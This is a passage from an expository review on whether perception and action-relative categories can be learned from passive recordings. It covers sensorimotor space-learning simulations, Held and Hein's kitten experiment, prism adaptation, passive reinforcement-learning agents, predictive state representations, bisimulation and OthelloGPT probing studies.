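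The sound agent shows how a new dimension could arise. People can hear that a tune has moved up in pitch, but they cannot cancel the move by retuning their ears, so they have no reason to treat pitch as a direction of travel. The mathematics is not specific to sound, and a receiver that tunes itself across radio frequencies, which no human sense covers, could meet the same conditions. The agent also needs suitable surroundings, and Terekhov and O'Regan assume a piano exercise in which the same chord often returns at a different pitch. They describe the agent but do not report a simulation of it.

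Changes in brightness could add an extra dimension in a similar way. Laflaquière and colleagues point out that an agent able to adjust the sensitivity of its sensors could cancel an overall change in brightness, and so would count brightness as another dimension of space. The simulated rat could adjust its pupils, but its light sources moved without dimming. If they had all dimmed together, the algorithm would probably have found seven dimensions.

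Terekhov and O'Regan call the sound agent's notion of space "incorrect" because it doesn't correspond to physical space. Laflaquière and colleagues use the same word about brightness, but add that such a representation would still be useful to the agent. For action-relative categories, usefulness matters more than correspondence to physical space. The sound agent's groupings depend on what it can undo, and a correct map of the room would not help it.

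### Recovering neighbourhoods and distances

Laflaquière and colleagues went on to reconstruct the layout of space with a simulated robot arm. The arm has three segments and four joints, and it carries an eye with six light receptors. The eye views a single object made of ten points of light. The arm has one more joint than it needs to place and orient the eye in a plane, so many combinations of joint angles give the same view. The researchers grouped the combinations that give the same view and called each group a point of view.

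They then moved the object and had the arm cancel each change in the input. The arm found 648 compensating positions. When the researchers rearranged the lights instead, they treated the change as one that the arm could not cancel. To map the positions, they measured the distances between points of view in joint angles. The map had the right topology, with neighbouring positions next to each other. But it curled into a tube, because equal movements of the eye can require very unequal movements of the joints.

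To correct the distances, the researchers had the arm compensate for the same object movement from many different starting positions. These compensations must be equally long because they cancel the same displacement, so the researchers replaced their lengths with the average, redrew the map and repeated the process ten times. The tube flattened into a regular sheet. Routes planned as straight lines on this map moved the eye in a straight line, whereas those planned on the earlier map had moved it along a curve.

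These results depend heavily on shortcuts, as Laflaquière and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers computed the arm's compensating movements from a formula for its geometry and the object's actual displacement, rather than having the arm find them by monitoring its receptors. The same formula kept the eye's orientation constant, so the agent's space could not have included rotation. The method would also struggle in an ordinary room. If the eye follows one moving object, everything that stayed still shifts in the opposite direction in its view, so no single movement restores the whole input.

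### Symmetries and still images

Machine-learning researchers face a related problem in deciding how a model should divide up its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs. Irina Higgins and colleagues propose an answer based on symmetries in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Symmetries are changes that alter some properties of the world and leave others alone. For example, sliding a dot sideways changes its horizontal position but not its height. Under this definition, an embedding is disentangled if each kind of symmetry affects only its own part of the embedding.

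The embedding also has to follow the change correctly. If w is a state of the world, f(w) is its embedding and g is a symmetry, then

f(g · w) = g · f(w)

On the left, the dot moves and then the model computes the embedding. On the right, the model computes the embedding and then applies the operation that represents the move. Both must give the same numbers.

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that unordered still images cannot determine the effects of an agent's actions. In one of their examples, repeating an action changes the agent's colour from red to green to blue and back to red in one world, but from red to blue to green and back to red in another. The same set of images could come from either world, so to tell them apart the learner needs transitions, each consisting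 of an observation, an action and the next observation.

In the title, "interaction" means training on transitions like these. The learner does not have to choose the actions, so it could train on a log of someone else's. The proof also does not cover video, which shows frames in order but does not record the actions. If the colours could change in either direction, a video of three colours would show every colour following every other. A video of six colours in a circle would show which ones are neighbours, but not which direction each command moves. *How actions are inferred from recordings, and what is missed* examines what a learner can recover in such cases.

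Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used a dot on a plane whose opposite edges join, so that a dot leaving on the right reappears on the left. A network trained only on still images learned two numbers that matched the dot's coordinates, apart from their scale. It therefore recovered the layout without any information about actions, but it did not learn how each move changes the coordinates, including the jump from one edge to the other. A second network learned this from transitions.

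Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also wanted each move to act on the embedding as a simple rotation. This takes four numbers, because each of the two coordinates runs in a circle and a circle needs two numbers. The network trained on still images used only two numbers even when it had four available. A network trained on 15,000 transitions learned the rotations almost exactly, but its designers had restricted each move in advance to its own pair of numbers. Without this restriction, the network still learned what the moves did but mixed the horizontal and vertical coordinates, so knowledge of the actions was not enough to separate them. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments*, published the following year, reported that its authors knew of no practical method for learning such representations.

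Many actions that matter for affordances are not symmetries. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of eating an item, which the agent may be unable to reverse. Terekhov and O'Regan's method has a similar limit because it relies on changes that the agent can cancel. The method might explain how an agent comes to treat two views as showing the same thing in different places, but not how the agent learns that something is edible or will break.

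### Whether the agent has to act

Terekhov and O'Regan write that an agent's own actions are crucial for acquiring the notion of space, and they cite Richard Held and Alan Hein's experiment with kittens, the subject of *Whether learning to perceive requires moving oneself*. Terekhov and O'Regan's simulation supports a narrower claim, that the learner needs a record of the retina's position at each light reading, in some consistent code, but does not need to have moved the retina. In the simulation, the retina sweeps over a fixed grid, and the agent does not control its jumps. Another computer given the saved body-sense values and light readings would calculate the same 8,281 functions.

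Laflaquière (2018), in *Grounding the Experience of a Visual Field through Sensorimotor Contingencies*, simulates a camera that is sharp in the centre and coarse at the edges, so the same feature produces different signals in different parts of the camera. The paper argues for a stronger claim, that a naive agent can learn which signals come from the same feature only by actively exploring. But the camera moved at random, using eight possible movements, so a log of those movements would again contain everything the learner used.

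Most recordings do not include such a log. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) shows why this is a problem, using an agent that slides two light sensors along a line. Plotting one sensor's readings against the other's produces a curve, and the same movements in different surroundings produce a completely different curve. The readings alone offer no obvious description of space that holds in both places. A large set of ordered recordings might still yield one. For example, if a scanner sweeps at a steady rate, the time of each reading can stand in for the body sense. In the small example above, the row numbers of the table would have worked as well as the squares.

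Terekhov and O'Regan grant that an agent that knows in advance that space exists may be able to reconstruct it without acting. Many image models start with a similar advantage. Their inputs arrive as a grid of pixels, and a convolutional network applies the same filters across the grid. As Laflaquière notes, this assumes that a feature looks the same wherever it appears in the image. Such a network could well represent space without moving a camera. But its designers have built in the kind of space they know. If some other body could move along a dimension that its designers cannot, the network would have to learn that dimension from the data or from that body's actions.

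The agents in these studies are also very small, and their designers specified in advance what they should look for. Terekhov and O'Regan call their algorithm ad hoc and leave open how an agent could discover the φ functions on its own. The tray agent's body sense determines where its retina is, whereas a walking robot can repeat the same leg movement and end up somewhere new each time. Terekhov and O'Regan say the algorithm would need improvement to deal with legs. The mathematics clearly predicts that an agent's space will gain or lose dimensions with the changes it can cancel, but these simulations do not show that a large network would learn space in this way.

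## Whether learning to perceive requires moving oneself

Terekhov and O'Regan's simulated agents could have learned about space from a log of someone else's movements. The question of whether animals can learn to see this way is older, and the best-known evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Later experiments have made it much harder to interpret, although writers on perception and action often cite it as proof that seeing depends on moving.

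### A kitten that walks and a kitten that rides

Held and Hein worked with ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in darkness until they were strong enough to pull the apparatus. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten could walk around in a harness at one end of a pivoting bar, while the other rode in a small gondola at the opposite end. A mechanical linkage made the gondola turn and advance whenever the walker did, so both kittens received nearly the same visual input. The passenger could move its head and legs, but its steps did not move the gondola.

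Held and Hein then gave the kittens three tests. A kitten with normal sight stretches out its paws as someone lowers it towards a table, and it blinks when an object rushes at its face. It also avoids the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far below the other. The walking kittens passed all three tests, and the passengers failed them. The passengers could still follow a moving hand with their eyes, and they soon caught up once they could run freely in a lit room.

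All three tests require a movement, so a kitten could fail them either because it did not see depth or because it saw depth but had not learned how to respond. Research at Dalhousie University shows that visual abilities can develop at very different speeds. In *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens* (2021), kittens that had spent their first six weeks in total darkness could follow a swinging ball within a day of first seeing light. Yet dark-reared kittens took an average of five and a half days to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones, and about three months to see detail as fine as other kittens their age could see. These kittens walked freely once they were in the light, so the results do not test Held and Hein's hypothesis, but they do show that "learning to see" covers several abilities, which may not all depend on movement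 in the same way.

In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether riding had made the passengers timid. Each kitten now alternated between walking, when it could see with only one eye, and riding, when it could see with only the other. It stretched out its paws and avoided the cliff when using the eye it had walked with, but did neither when using the other. General timidity cannot explain this difference within the same animal. A difference in attention still could, since a kitten may look around more carefully while walking than while riding.

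The same researchers found that kittens that had first ridden as passengers needed more hours of walking to acquire the paw response than kittens that had always walked. In the gondola, their view had changed independently of their leg movements, and they may have had to unlearn this before learning the normal connection between the two.

### Goggles, wheelchairs and toy cars

Held based his theory largely on experiments with adults wearing prisms that shift or bend the view. People who reach for a cup through such prisms miss it at first, then correct their aim, and miss in the opposite direction when the prisms come off. In 1958, Held and Hein had people watch one of their hands through a prism. Some moved the hand themselves, while an experimenter moved it for the others. Only those who moved the hand themselves learned to correct for the shift. In 1961, Held and a colleague found the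 same difference between prism wearers who walked around and those who were pushed in a wheelchair.

Held's explanation was that the nervous system learns which sensory changes follow which motor commands. In Mossio and Taraborelli's notation, a passenger receives the sensory input S without the motor commands M that normally accompany it. A third experiment, from 1964, complicates the idea that control is what matters, because people who drove the wheelchair themselves still failed to adapt in the way that walkers did. Held and Mikaelian concluded that the feedback has to come from the activity the person is relearning, in this case walking. Alternatively, people new to wheelchairs may have needed more time.

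Other laboratories struggled to reproduce Held's results. At least seven studies published between 1964 and 1979 found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and two found that people could adapt without moving at all. One of the seven, *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space* (Gyr, Willey and Henry, 1979), repeated part of an experiment by Held and Rekosh on prisms that make straight lines look curved. In the original experiment, people moved through a scene made up only of random spots, so they had no straight edges to help them. Those who walked adapted to the curvature much more than those who rode. Gyr and colleagues tried two prism orientations, including one they thought should work better than the original, and neither reproduced the effect. They suggested studying the prisms and the demands on people's attention more closely, and said researchers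 might need to re-examine the evidence for sensorimotor processes in perception as a whole.

These failures fit better with a rival explanation, that people adapt by noticing a mismatch between what they see and what they feel. Someone looking at their own hand through a prism sees it in one place and feels it in another. The mismatch is the same whether they move the hand or someone else does, so a passive participant who notices it has the information needed to correct it. By the late 1970s, most researchers had concluded that moving oneself helps people adapt but is not essential.

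The kitten experiment was particularly hard to repeat. In 1988, Walk and colleagues tested whether the passengers had learned little because they had nothing interesting to look at. Some of their kittens could not walk around but could watch toy cars race on a track. Others rode in a go-cart that they could start by lifting their heads against a switch. Both groups later distinguished the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not.

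These kittens learned about depth without walking, but the ones watching the cars moved their heads often, and a head movement shifts near objects across the view more than far ones. Walk and colleagues attributed the learning to attention. Their experiment can't separate the effect of attention from that of head movement, because a kitten paying attention to a car turns its head to watch it.

Gibson had expected such a result. In a 1967 note on experiments with distorting goggles, he granted that voluntary head movements might help people attend to new invariants, but thought that "passive movements should be sufficient". In his theory, a passenger can pick up the same invariants as a walker, whereas in O'Regan and Noë's, the passenger gets less practice in sensorimotor contingencies. Gibson's wife Eleanor, a developmental psychologist, was closer to Held on this point. She thought the kind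 of affordance in the kitten experiment could be learned only through guided action.

### Helpful, necessary or part of the process

The claim that perception depends on action can mean several things. In 2010, Hanne De Jaegher, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Shaun Gallagher distinguished three roles that a factor can play, and Di Paolo later helped apply the distinction to perceptual learning. A *contextual* factor affects how something happens but not whether it does, as a warm kitchen makes bread dough rise faster. An *enabling* factor is causally necessary, as an oven is for baking bread. A *constitutive* factor is part of the thing itself, as flour is part of bread.

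If Walk's result holds, walking is at most a contextual factor in learning to tell a deep drop from a shallow one. Moving one's own hand is likewise at most a contextual factor in adapting to prisms, since people in several laboratories adapted without doing so. Head and eye movements could still be an enabling condition in both cases, because the experimenters rarely prevented them. A stronger test would have to control what reaches the retina as well as where the body goes.

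The case that moving oneself enables perceptual learning is stronger when the learner has to find out what its own body can do. The psychologist Karen Adolph found that babies who have learned to avoid a risky drop as crawlers do not automatically avoid it when they begin to walk. They can presumably still see the drop, but they don't yet know how it relates to their new way of moving, and they seem to need experience of walking to learn this.

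The constitutive claim is harder to test. If animals never learned without acting, that would fit an enabling role just as well as a constitutive one. If they did learn while sitting still, a defender could answer that they were acting by attending. Enactivists, who hold that perception is something an organism does, often count shifts of attention as activity. By this definition, Walk's attentive kittens were active learners, so the experiment doesn't count against the claim. But the definition also makes the claim less informative about recordings, because an animal that sits and watches a film attentively would be active too, although it chose nothing in the film.

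People in the same "active" or "passive" group can also differ in what they do. A person can start a movement, steer it or merely monitor it, and passive participants in different studies have done these things to different degrees. In one study, an experimenter moved the arms of blindfolded people in the passive group towards a source of sound. One of them said afterwards that she had been practically asleep, while another had paid close attention to how his arm was moving.

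The command to move can affect perception even in adults, who have already learned to see. Mark Wexler showed people moving dots that were compatible with more than one arrangement in depth. Which arrangement they saw depended on whether they moved their own heads or an experimenter moved their heads for them, even though the same pattern reached the eye. The motor command is therefore a separate source of information, at least when the visual input is ambiguous. A recording without motor commands would remain ambiguous unless something else in the data resolved the ambiguity.

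### People born without hands

People born without hands have watched others use them all their lives, so they are the nearest human equivalent of a model that learns about manual actions from video. They are also a good test of the theory that we recognise an action by silently imitating it, because someone who has never had hands should have nothing to imitate manual actions with.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without typical arms and a comparison group of 27 others. An actress mimed twenty manual actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. Participants saw each action in 14 clips of increasing length, from about a third of a second to about two and a half seconds, and had to identify it. The eight needed a median of 4.3 clips and the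 comparison group 4.7. These results showed no sign that a lack of manual experience had put the eight at a disadvantage.

The second test reduced an actor to 12 moving dots, most of them at his joints. Twenty of the actions depended on the arms, and another twenty, such as walking backwards, did not. Here the results differed:

| | Arm actions recognised, out of 20 (median) | Other actions recognised, out of 20 (median) |
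|---|---|---|
| People born without typical arms, but with legs | 10 | 18 |
| Comparison group | 14 | 17 |

The eighth participant, who was born without typical arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same twenty arm actions in ordinary video, nearly everyone recognised nearly all of them, so the difficulty came from the dots. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people usually recognise an action by matching it to a stored visual description, and silently imitate it when they can't find a match. Imitating the movement may keep it in memory long enough for them to identify it.

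This conclusion reverses the researchers' earlier one. In a study of five of the same people, three struggled with the dots and two did not, which the researchers took as evidence that vision alone could be enough. The enlarged group is still small and varied. One member, for example, had working hands a few centimetres below the shoulders and so could presumably imitate some finger movements. Comparing the two groups directly on arm actions gave only weak evidence of a deficit. The evidence is stronger when arm actions are compared with the other actions, which accounts for differences in how well people read the dots overall.

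People may also draw on the ability to move a hand when they judge whether a picture shows a left or a right one. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) showed photographs of hands in easy and awkward postures to 17 people born with one hand, 16 people who had lost a hand and 21 people with two. On the awkward postures, those born with one hand were slower than the other two groups combined and slower than the amputees alone, but not significantly slower than the two-handed group alone.

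Surprisingly, the participants who lacked a hand made more mistakes about the hand they had than about the missing one. Maimon-Mor and colleagues traced this to guessing, since participants who were unsure tended to answer that the picture showed the missing hand. Once the analysis allowed for this bias, all three groups were about equally good at telling left from right. The deficit is therefore mainly in speed, and only for difficult pictures.

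The amputees provide more direct evidence for a role of motor control. Many people who have lost a hand still feel it and can "move" it. Among 15 such people, those who could tap their phantom fingers against the thumb more quickly also judged the pictures more quickly, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Their age when they lost the hand, and therefore how long they had been able to watch themselves use it, made no clear difference. The correlation is hard to attribute to visual experience because a phantom hand is invisible. People who are quicker at one task may be quicker at another for unrelated reasons, but the correlation remained after the researchers controlled for tapping speed with the other hand.

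For recognising other people's actions, then, having hands seems to be contextual. Ostarek and Bottini (2021) reach a similar conclusion in their review, *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. They include evidence that people born without hands, when watching someone else's hand move, look ahead to where it is going. Some are also slower to judge pictures of hands when the postures are awkward, an effect researchers had once taken as a sign of silent imitation. They could have learned which postures are awkward by seeing how rarely other people adopt them.

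Ostarek and Bottini warn against concluding that bodily experience is unnecessary in general, because someone who cannot use hands can still see them, and visual experience may make up for the missing experience. They propose looking at things that people can experience through only one sense, such as colour. People blind from birth judge the meanings of verbs such as "sparkle" and "glimmer" much as sighted people do, perhaps because brightness and flicker have counterparts in sound and touch. But they often don't know what colour an animal typically is, and what sighted people say about animals is an unreliable guide to their colour.

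A model trained on video should therefore do best with manual actions whose results are easy to see. The force needed to open a jar is harder to learn, because two jars can look alike until someone tries the lid. The people in these studies also had far more experience to draw on than such a model does. They could act with their feet, mouths or partial limbs, so they knew what it is like to reach for something or fail to grip it.

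### Two agents and one stream of data

Software can give two learners exactly the same experience, which Held and Hein could only approximate. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) built a version of the kitten experiment with pairs of agents learning to play Atari games. One agent played, and both learned from recordings of its play. The two agents had the same design and received identical batches of data in the same order, but their networks started from different random settings. The passive agent played only when the researchers measured its score.

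Each agent was a network that looks at the screen and estimates, for every possible move, how many points will eventually follow. It then usually makes the move with the highest estimate. In simplified form, it learns by adjusting its estimate Q for move a on screen s towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a*)

Here r is the number of points the move earned, s′ is the next screen, a* is the move that looks best there, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later points count for less. If a move earns 1 point, γ is 0.99 and a* has an estimate of 10, the target is 10.9.

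Ostrovski and colleagues ran this experiment on 57 games. The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for their active partners. After 100 million steps of play, the two agents preferred different moves on more than three quarters of the screens, on average. They tended to agree about the value of the moves the active agent usually made, but less about the value of the alternatives.

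Suppose that at a junction in a maze, turning left leads to 10 points and turning right to 2. The active agent has learned this and nearly always turns left. The passive agent's network was trained on very few right turns and wrongly estimates their value at 11, so when it plays, it goes right and scores 2. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would also have gone right, but the low score would have entered its training data and corrected the estimate. The results of the passive agent's own choices never enter the training data, so it can keep making the same mistake.

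Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes of the passive agent's failure. One is that the targets in the formula depend on the network's own estimates, so a wrong estimate can spread to others. To test this, they gave the passive agent targets calculated by the active one. The inflated estimates disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. These errors therefore worsen the problem but are not its main cause.

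The data's coverage of alternative moves mattered more. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's, because the recordings contained more of the alternatives. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous move instead of carrying out the new one, made no substantial difference. A larger store of past games helped somewhat, but data from the passive agent's own play helped much more. The gap between their scores shrank substantially when this data made up 10 to 20 per cent of each batch, and disappeared when it made up half.

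The remaining cause is the way a network generalises. A lookup table with a separate entry for every screen and move would leave the entry for an untried move blank, whereas a network assigns that move a value by extrapolating from moves in its training data. The gap was smaller for wider networks, which have more room to treat cases separately, but larger for deeper ones. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

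In the "forked" version, the researchers trained an agent to play well and then copied it. The original stopped learning and kept playing, while the copy continued to train on the original's games. Although the copy began with the same network and learned from games played just as it would have played them, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. This happened even when the researchers replaced the formula above with ordinary prediction of the points the original went on to score. The copy's predictions were accurate for the moves it saw, but training had disturbed its estimates for other moves, and a single inflated estimate can be enough to change what an agent does.

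### Seeing the screen and choosing a move

The passive agents had more information than Held and Hein's passengers. Each record contained the screen, the move and the next screen, so the agents received both S and M. They still failed, but the researchers measured their game scores, which reflect control. An agent could represent the ball, the paddle and the bricks perfectly well and still lose because it overrated one move. The failure therefore doesn't show that a log of someone else's actions is not enough for learning to perceive.

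One additional experiment suggests that much of the problem does lie in choosing moves. Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to copy the active network's outputs instead of learning from points. With the same games as before, the gap shrank greatly, and in some games it closed. The passive network could evidently learn enough from those screens to play much better once it had better information about what each move was worth. In another experiment, the passive agent used most of the active agent's layers and trained only the last, and it played just as well. This result is harder to interpret because the shared layers may have contained better perceptual features, or they may simply have left the passive agent less freedom to generalise badly, which is the explanation Ostrovski and colleagues favour.

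The distinction between control and perception is less sharp for action-relative categories, whose boundaries lie where some action stops working. A learner can locate such a boundary only if its data include attempts on both sides or something else that reveals the limit. Skilled agents tend to stay on the side where the action works. Recordings of careful drivers show thousands of bends but very few skids, so a model could learn to represent the road in detail and still estimate poorly how fast is too fast for a given bend. Yaseen and colleagues' narrow gripper had the opposite problem, with many failures and few successes in its trials.

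The passive Atari agents improved when another agent's play became more varied, even though they still controlled none of it, which is a practical reason to separate the source of the data from its coverage. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who had trained agents successfully on recordings alone. Agarwal's agents learned from all 200 million steps of another agent's training, including its early mistakes, whereas the passive agents in the main experiment drew on only the latest million. An agent's own play efficiently provides the right data because it automatically tests whatever the agent currently has wrong, but a large and varied archive can contain some of the same tests by chance.

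Ostrovski and colleagues went further and conjectured that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data unless designers add strong constraints. Later work has found ways around the problem. In 2025, Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented Dreamer 4, an agent that obtained diamonds in Minecraft in a small share of its attempts without playing the game during training, though getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They first trained a model on recordings of human players to predict what happens in the game, then had the agent practise inside that model.

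Dreamer 4 acted while learning, but only in a simulation built from recordings. It could try a move that no player had made in that situation and receive a predicted result. The recordings limit the accuracy of these predictions, so a mistake in the model could persist however much the agent practiced. Still, the agent's success shows that a passively trained model can contain enough about the effects of actions for another system to learn a long and difficult task from it. The recordings included some of the players' mouse and keyboard inputs, which gave the model information about what had caused each change on the screen. The video models described in *How actions are inferred from recordings, and what is missed*, which researchers later supply with robot data, also depend on a limited amount of such information.

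## Which situations a passive predictor treats as the same

To benefit from experience, a learner has to treat some situations as the same and ignore the differences between them. Researchers in several fields have worked out which differences an ideal learner can safely ignore. Those differences depend on whether the learner predicts what it will observe, predicts the results of its own actions, or tries to earn rewards.

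An example shows how the answers differ. A camera films each of the identical-looking doors in an office corridor for a day. In the morning, a caretaker turns a key in every lock and leaves. The locks are worn, so a clockwise turn leaves a door locked with probability 0.9 and an anticlockwise turn with probability 0.1. Afterwards the doors all still look the same. For the rest of the day, a learner could treat a door that had a clockwise turn and a door that had an anticlockwise turn as being in the same situation or in different ones.

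### A learner that only watches

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, gave the rule for a learner that only predicts. Two histories h and h′ belong together if

P(f | h) = P(f | h′) for every possible future f

A future here is a sequence of later observations, of any length. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the resulting groups causal states, although "causal" means only that one kind of event regularly follows another. They proved that causal states predict as well as the full history does, and that no other grouping predicts as well with as little memory. The proof assumes that the statistics of the process stay the same over time.

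If nobody tries a handle all day, every door stays shut and people walk past equally often, whether the caretaker locked or unlocked the doors. The two histories lead to identical futures, so the rule treats them as the same.

Now suppose that a cleaner who doesn't know which doors are locked tries each handle with probability 0.2. The futures are no longer the same:

| What the camera films | After a clockwise turn | After an anticlockwise turn |
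|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries the handle | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The cleaner tries it and the door opens | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| The cleaner tries it and the door stays shut | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The rule now separates the two histories. It does so without any information about what handles are for or what the cleaner wants.

### A learner that acts

In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations, which describe a situation by the results of experiments that an agent could carry out in it. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, call such an experiment a test. It pairs a sequence of actions a₁ … aₖ with a sequence of observations o₁ … oₖ. Two histories belong together if, for every test of every length,

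P(o₁ … oₖ | h, a₁ … aₖ) = P(o₁ … oₖ | h′, a₁ … aₖ)

Under this rule, two situations are the same if, whatever the agent did next, it would have the same chance of seeing each possible result in both. Singh and colleagues treat a system that nobody can influence as the special case with only one action, where the rule becomes Shalizi and Crutchfield's. The general rule is close to a mathematical version of O'Regan and Noë's theory. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how far designers can simplify a simulated world without an agent noticing, and mentions sensorimotor contingencies as one of the things the simulation could focus on.

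For an agent with a hand, the test "turn the handle, see the door open" has probability 0.1 after a clockwise turn and 0.9 after an anticlockwise one. The rule concerns what would happen if the agent tried the handle, so it separates the two histories even if nobody has ever been filmed trying one.

Watching someone else try an action does not always show what would happen if the agent tried it. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) stresses that the actions in a test are interventions, not observations. Suppose 10 per cent of doors are unlocked after a clockwise turn, and the only people who try the handles are staff who usually know which doors are locked. They try 30 per cent of unlocked doors and 1 per cent of locked ones. After a clockwise turn, the camera films a successful attempt with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and a failed one with probability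 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. About 77 per cent of the filmed attempts succeed, but an agent without the staff's knowledge would succeed only 10 per cent of the time. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) states the general result that, without further assumptions or experiments, predicting recorded events accurately does not determine what would follow from other actions.

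The groups also depend on which actions the agent has. Suppose the doors have no locks or handles, and a bolt on the inside holds each one shut. The caretaker takes steel bolts from one box and brass bolts from another, and paints them all grey. Someone pushing from the corridor opens neither kind of door, and someone inside can slide either kind of bolt by hand. Every test a human body can perform gives the same result for both, so the rule merges them. An agent in the corridor with an electromagnet instead of a hand might drag a steel bolt aside with probability 0.9 and a brass one with probability 0, so for this agent the rule separates steel from brass. This is a foreign category on a dimension that human hands do not use.

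### A learner that seeks rewards

An agent that wants rewards can ignore anything that makes no difference to what it can earn. The rule for this is called bisimulation, and it usually applies to states of the world, such as a locked door, instead of histories. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, states s and s′ belong together if, for every action a and every group C of equivalent states,

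r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a)

The first line requires each action to give the same immediate reward, r, in both states. The second requires each action to lead to each group with the same probability from both states.

The definition refers to the groups it is meant to produce, but *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a way to find them. The method starts with all states in one group and splits them repeatedly. Suppose an agent earns a point for every minute it spends inside a room. Being inside is the only rewarded state, so it splits off first. Turning the handle takes the agent into the rewarded group from an unlocked door but not from a locked one, so locked and unlocked split next. If a robot earns points only for polishing the corridor floor, and the doors don't affect the floor, locked and unlocked never split, even if the robot has a hand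 that can turn the handle.

A predictor and a reward-seeking agent can therefore differ in both directions on which situations they treat as the same. To predict the camera's pictures, the predictor has to separate red doors from green ones, because the colour will appear in later frames, while an agent that earns nothing from colour can merge them. In the corridor where nobody tries a handle, the predictor merges locked and unlocked doors, which an agent rewarded for getting inside must separate. Kim states the second point as a proposition that a state sufficient for prediction may be insufficient for control.

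Some versions of bisimulation are less demanding than the ordinary rule, which compares states under all actions, including ones that no sensible agent would take. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) describes a version that compares states under only one way of behaving, which is closer to what a passive model can learn from watching a single actor. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) considers grouping states relative to a set of skills instead of single movements, so an agent that learned a new skill, such as picking locks, might have to change how it groups doors.

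### Whose actions the categories fit

A passive model can form action-relative categories, but they are relative to whoever or whatever acts in the recordings. If the footage shows a cleaner, distinguishing locked doors from unlocked ones helps the model predict what happens next. If only a cat appears, the useful distinction is between latched doors and doors the cat can nudge open. If the footage includes an electromagnet, it becomes useful to distinguish steel bolts from brass ones.

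If there are several actors, the model may need to distinguish them too. A locked door will probably stay shut when a cleaner without a key approaches, but open when the caretaker arrives with a master key. A good prediction has to depend on both the person and the door, much as Yaseen and colleagues' network took both a description of the robot and the shape of the mug as input.

A recording can also reveal the difference between two situations when nobody acts on them. Steel bolts may leave rust stains that brass ones don't, and a passive predictor would then separate the two without a magnet present. Its category would suit the electromagnet by luck. People also describe the results of their attempts in words, which is one reason language models can judge affordances (see *Human affordances in models trained on text and images*). None of these cases requires the recording to mark which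 changes were actions, although the latent action models in *How actions are inferred from recordings, and what is missed* are designed to infer this.

### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

Researchers can test these ideas on board games, where they know the exact state of the game and every available move. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

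Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced OthelloGPT, a network that predicts Othello moves, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Most later studies use the version trained on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. Its training data listed the squares played, such as D3 and E3, but included no board, colours or rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly from games it did not play.

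In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to look for a representation of the board inside this network. A linear probe computes weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, so it can find only information that the network holds in a simple form. Probes trained to label each square black, white or empty were right at most 75 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most likely label for that square at that point in the game would be right about 62 per cent of the time. Probes trained to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the current player's point of view, reached 99.6 per cent.

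The researchers edited the network's internal numbers to check whether it used this information. They added the probe's direction for "mine" at every layer to turn an opponent's disc into the current player's. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missed moves and illegal ones. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, so it uses this information to predict moves.

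"Mine" refers here to a player in the recorded game, since the network has no discs of its own. This fits the idea that a passive model's categories are relative to whoever acts in its data. It also fits the causal-state rule. If you swap the colour of every disc and whose turn it is, the same moves remain legal now and for the rest of the game. Under random play, the two positions have identical futures, so an ideal predictor merges them and doesn't need to represent discs as black or white.

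The rule is probably not the whole explanation. Unless a player has had to pass, the number of discs on the board determines whose turn it is, so both positions of such a pair rarely arise, and the network could have kept black and white with little loss of accuracy. Coding by "mine" and "yours" may just be convenient, because the same calculation then works for both players. Nanda and colleagues note that this coding looks sensible in hindsight, given the symmetry of the game. Li and colleagues had looked for black and white, the categories a spectator would naturally use, and needed more complicated probes to recover the board than "mine" and "yours" require.

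### Boards that allow the same moves

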